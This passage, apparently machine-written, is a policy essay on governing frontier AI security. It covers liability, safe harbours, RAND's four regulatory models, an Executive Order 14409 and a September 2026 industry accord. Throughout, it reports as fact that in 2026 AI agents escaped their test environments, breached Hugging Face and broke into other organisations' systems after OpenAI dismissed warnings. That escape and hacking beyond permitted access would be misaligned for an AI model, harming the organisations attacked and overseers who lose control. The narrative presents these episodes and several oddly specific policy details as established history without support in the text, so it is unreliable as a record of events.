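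The case for liability is that software companies now gain more from new features than from security. Resilient Cyber calls this a market failure and cites Dempsey's view that some software liability is needed because companies won't fix the problem voluntarily. The newsletter also warns that rules can divert money from useful protection into paperwork. Liability has an advantage here because a court looks at the harm and what would have prevented it. But liability works slowly and does little about a theft that nobody discovers.

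### A safe harbour, with conditions

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it met a named standard. Companies like the certainty, and a small supplier could find out in advance how much security is enough. The state AI laws contain limited versions. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that opts in meets California's reporting duty by following the federal rule, and violates state law if it breaks that rule. The equivalent clause in Illinois covers the whole act, but the federal rule must also require independent audits. Neither clause protects a developer from lawsuits by people it has harmed.

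Full immunity would go too far because liability would no longer give a company a reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose the standard that protects Cedar does not cover the internet connection on its package server. Removing the connection would cost $200,000 and prevent $2.7 million of harm, but once Cedar met the standard, it would save nothing by doing so. If the safe harbour only halved Cedar's damages, removing the connection would still save it $1.35 million in damages on average, so it would have good reason to spend the $200,000.

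LiteLLM was displaying certificates when attackers compromised its packages, so a certificate alone should not give a company legal protection. Protection should also require that an outside auditor recently checked the system that failed. A company should lose its protection if it ignored a specific warning. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have relied on a certificate after the alert of 27 June, because it continued its tests.

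A safe harbour on these terms would be worth trying first for suppliers, because their duties are fairly settled and many are too small to survive an unpredictable lawsuit. Frontier developers have a weaker case for one, because no accepted standard yet covers the test environments where their worst failures of 2026 began.

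## Who should set and run the rules

Somebody would have to write a standard for test environments before a safe harbour could cover them. In their 2025 RAND report, Mitch and colleagues outline four ways the United States could decide who writes security rules for AI developers, who checks compliance and who deals with failures.

| Model | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What happens on failure |
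|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a law passed by Congress | The institute's inspectors, plus government hackers who test the riskiest developers | A repair plan, then fines, publicity or a halt to training or release |
| Authorisation for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for federal agencies | An outside assessor, plus regular scans | A repair plan, then loss of permission to supply agencies |
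| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and other interested groups | An outside auditor, whose work a committee reviews | A repair plan, then publicity or loss of the certificate |
| Self-regulation with public help | Each company, with government advice | The company, unless it asks for outside help | Whatever customers and investors decide |

Under self-regulation, the government could still share intelligence about attackers, try to break into a developer's systems at its request, and vet its staff.

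The government would sort developers into three tiers by how much computation they used for training. Cedar and Birch, the invented developers from earlier, would both be in the top tier because each used more than 10²⁶ operations. They would need a security plan capable of stopping state hackers, and would have to report significant incidents within 72 hours. These goals would generally match levels 3 and 4 of the RAND scale.

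If Cedar ignored an order to repair a critical failure, fines would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. But Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2%. Cedar would reach its $14 million cap within a day, which is less than the $20 million it saved in the earlier example by leaving out a safeguard. The power to halt Cedar's training would therefore deter it more than the fines.

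The federal-use model RAND described would have extended the White House budget office's 2022 policy on software suppliers. The office then withdrew that policy's attestation requirement in January 2026, so the model no longer has that requirement to build on. Industry certification would need a larger consortium than any that exists. The Frontier Model Forum or the Coalition for Secure AI could grow into one, but it would then have to publish its members' failures, which might discourage companies from joining.

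### How far to trust the ratings

Mitch and colleagues rate each model on three scales.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with public help | Low | Low | Low |

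These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried all four models on AI developers and measured the results. They draw on case studies and 17 interviews, but relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

The ratings also assume that each model is adequately staffed. Suppose a well-staffed agency would prevent 60% of serious breaches, an understaffed one 15%, and an industry consortium 30%. The agency would be the better choice only if it had more than a one in three chance of being well staffed.

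RAND says it examined seven American security regimes, but its report lists eight, covering chemical plants, nuclear reactors, electricity, health care, payment cards, cloud services and two kinds of defence contracting. No type of leadership was best in every industry. Regulators mostly used the threat of punishment, rather than punishment itself, to get weaknesses fixed. Small companies often struggled because they had no security staff to interpret the rules.

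The electricity industry's regime worked comparatively well. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The industry responded by forming a body, now called NERC, to run voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and in 2003 the grid had its largest blackout. NERC asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005. The industry still drafts the security standards, but they are now mandatory and a federal commission approves them.

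That arrangement uses the industry's knowledge without letting each company decide whether to comply. However, a 2019 government review found that the standards still did not fully cover a leading set of cybersecurity practices. Mitch and colleagues also give no figures on attacks before and after 2005, so the case is better evidence about how to make rules binding than about how much security they add.

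Security regulation has struggled in health care. The federal health-privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. In the law's early years, the health department relied mainly on these organisations' self-assessments and seldom audited them without a complaint or breach. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. At one point it had only 60 investigators, at most one for every 16,000 organisations. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the audits were too narrow to assess how well electronic records were protected.

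The shortage of investigators matters less for frontier AI. The experts who drafted the EU's security code expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, so 60 inspectors would be plenty if they had the right expertise. The failure of self-assessment is more relevant, because it also happened in defence contracting. The Pentagon had let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment.

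### Executive Order 14409

Current federal policy is closest to self-regulation with public help. President Trump set out much of it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order creates the flaw clearinghouse described earlier and a voluntary process for testing models before release.

1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
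2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes them as coming before public release. If Cedar planned to give a model to selected hospitals on 1 October and to everyone in December, the government's access could begin on 1 September.

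An earlier draft of the executive order included a request for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House withdrew a version in May after David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, raised concerns about its effect on the industry, the news site NOTUS reported. Trump said he had worried that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026).

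The order would probably not have prevented the July breach of Hugging Face. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Most of the escaped agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the government would have had no 30-day period in which to examine it. The benchmarks measure what a model can do, and this part of the order does not require developers to show that their weights or test environments are secure.

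### Who checks the NSA?

Several agencies share the work on the benchmarks, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others, decides which models count as covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also hacks foreign computers to gather intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

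The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

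This would avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted audits in Gujarat, where polluters chose and paid their auditors. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is wrong. The assessors would be more independent if the Commerce Department appointed them and their disagreements went to Congress in classified form.

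The Federation also wants the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get cybersecurity help, but doesn't say how they could qualify for early access. Publishing the criteria would have few drawbacks, since it would reveal little to attackers, and it would make it harder for developers to favour their best customers. Independent assessment would take time, but a short review could fit within the 30 days if the assessors and the NSA tested the model at the same time.

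### The accord of 29 September

After the summer's break-ins, the White House asked developers for another set of promises. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

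A separate executive order issued the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", a change that does not improve security.

The signed text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

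- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

On paper, the promise about hacking covers the failures of 2026 better than any of the four laws described earlier. None of those laws expressly requires a developer to seal its test environments. The promise of an outside audit also goes further than California's law.

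But the auditor only has to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. That check would have been enough to expose the problem at OpenAI, which had intended its test machines to reach only software packages, but it would be less useful at a company that never intended to restrict its tests. The state laws have the same weakness.

A company that breaks the accord might still face legal trouble. If Cedar publicly promised an independent audit and never arranged one, an attorney general could argue that it had deceived its customers, much as California now argues about OpenAI's statements on testing. But that argument requires a false statement, so it would not apply to a company that openly abandoned the accord.

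Opinions differ on how much the accord achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The article also says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. For now, the administration prefers cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing.

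### Can Washington override the states?

State laws are the main exception to this voluntary approach, and the administration has tried to limit them. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order among the president's measures to protect American AI innovation. That order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the president's advisers to recommend a federal law that would override many of those laws.

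An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can override a state law by passing a federal one, and a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Neither the June order nor the September accord binds developers to a security standard, so they contain little that a state law could conflict with. States have continued to act. Illinois signed its audit law in July 2026, and California sued OpenAI in November.

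Companies have a reasonable case for a single national law. California, New York and Illinois already count their reporting deadlines from different moments, and tracking the differences does not make a developer more secure. If 20 more states passed their own versions, each new rule would take time that security staff could spend patching or reviewing logs.

The replacement for the state laws matters more than whether Congress overrides them. If Congress cancelled them and left developers with only the accord, no company would face a fine for ignoring its own security framework, and the Illinois audits would never begin. A national law could instead replace a state duty only where it sets one at least as strong, which is the principle behind California's and Illinois' safe-harbour clauses. Companies would then get most of the benefit of a single rule without a gap in protection.

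### The case for binding rules

Mitch and colleagues found that the voluntary frameworks developers published differed on how to test models, when to strengthen security and which protections to promise. Some companies published less. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time dismissed fears of societal threats from advanced AI as "preposterously ridiculous".

Competition can stop a company from adopting a safeguard it would otherwise choose. Suppose a safeguard costs Cedar $10 million, delays its next model by a month and prevents an average of $25 million in losses. If a rival releases on time, Cedar also loses $40 million in sales, so adopting the safeguard alone leaves it $25 million worse off. If a rule requires both companies to adopt the safeguard and both release a month later, neither takes customers from the other and Cedar ends up $15 million better off. Cedar might therefore support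 a rule requiring a safeguard that it would not adopt voluntarily.

The September accord is also a second attempt. In the Biden-Harris Administration's 2023 *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, seven companies promised internal and external security testing before release. Brundage and colleagues found that, more than two years later, most outside evaluators still had only the access of ordinary users. Basu notes that on the day of the new accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

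This evidence justifies outside checks more clearly than it does detailed rules. A binding law already covered the health-care providers in RAND's study, but many neglected basic protections until someone checked.

### The case for cooperation

Companies have done useful things that no law required. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview and searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI published a long technical account of its failure. If a company expects a fine for every admission, it may ask its lawyers to write such an account, and other developers would learn less from it.

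Rules also become outdated quickly. RAND's sketch of a government regime relies on training-compute thresholds, which can miss a model that becomes more dangerous through better methods. Regulators can also lose their powers. The legal authority for America's chemical-plant security rules expired in 2023, leaving the government unable to enforce them.

Security rules may hurt small firms most. If protection against state hackers costs $30 million a year for any company in RAND's top tier, that is 4% of Cedar's revenue but 38% of Birch's, and Birch might have to stop training large models. Exempting Birch would leave an equally dangerous model poorly guarded. Public help is a better answer. Government teams already test defence contractors' security for free, and Birch could get the same tests and help with vetting its staff.

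A compulsory waiting period could also slow defenders. Maintainers in Project Glasswing released about 100 patches a month between May and November. If the government had held the model back for 90 days instead of 30, and maintainers had then worked at the same pace, every patch would have arrived two months later, leaving them about 200 patches behind. The delay would matter most if attackers got a similar model elsewhere in the meantime. A developer could avoid some of it by giving the government access before the model is finished.

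These are good reasons to keep early access voluntary for now and to write rules that specify results rather than particular tools, but they are weaker reasons to leave developers without any binding duties. Checking before a dangerous test that the test environment has no outside connection takes little effort, barely delays defenders, and will still be sensible when models are much better.

The two approaches could be combined on the model of the electricity industry. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could write the first draft of the standard. Congress would need to give a federal agency the power to reject a weak draft, enforce an adequate one and inspect companies that did not sign. The agency should also be able to write the standard itself if the companies miss a deadline, because otherwise they could avoid binding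 rules by not finishing a draft.
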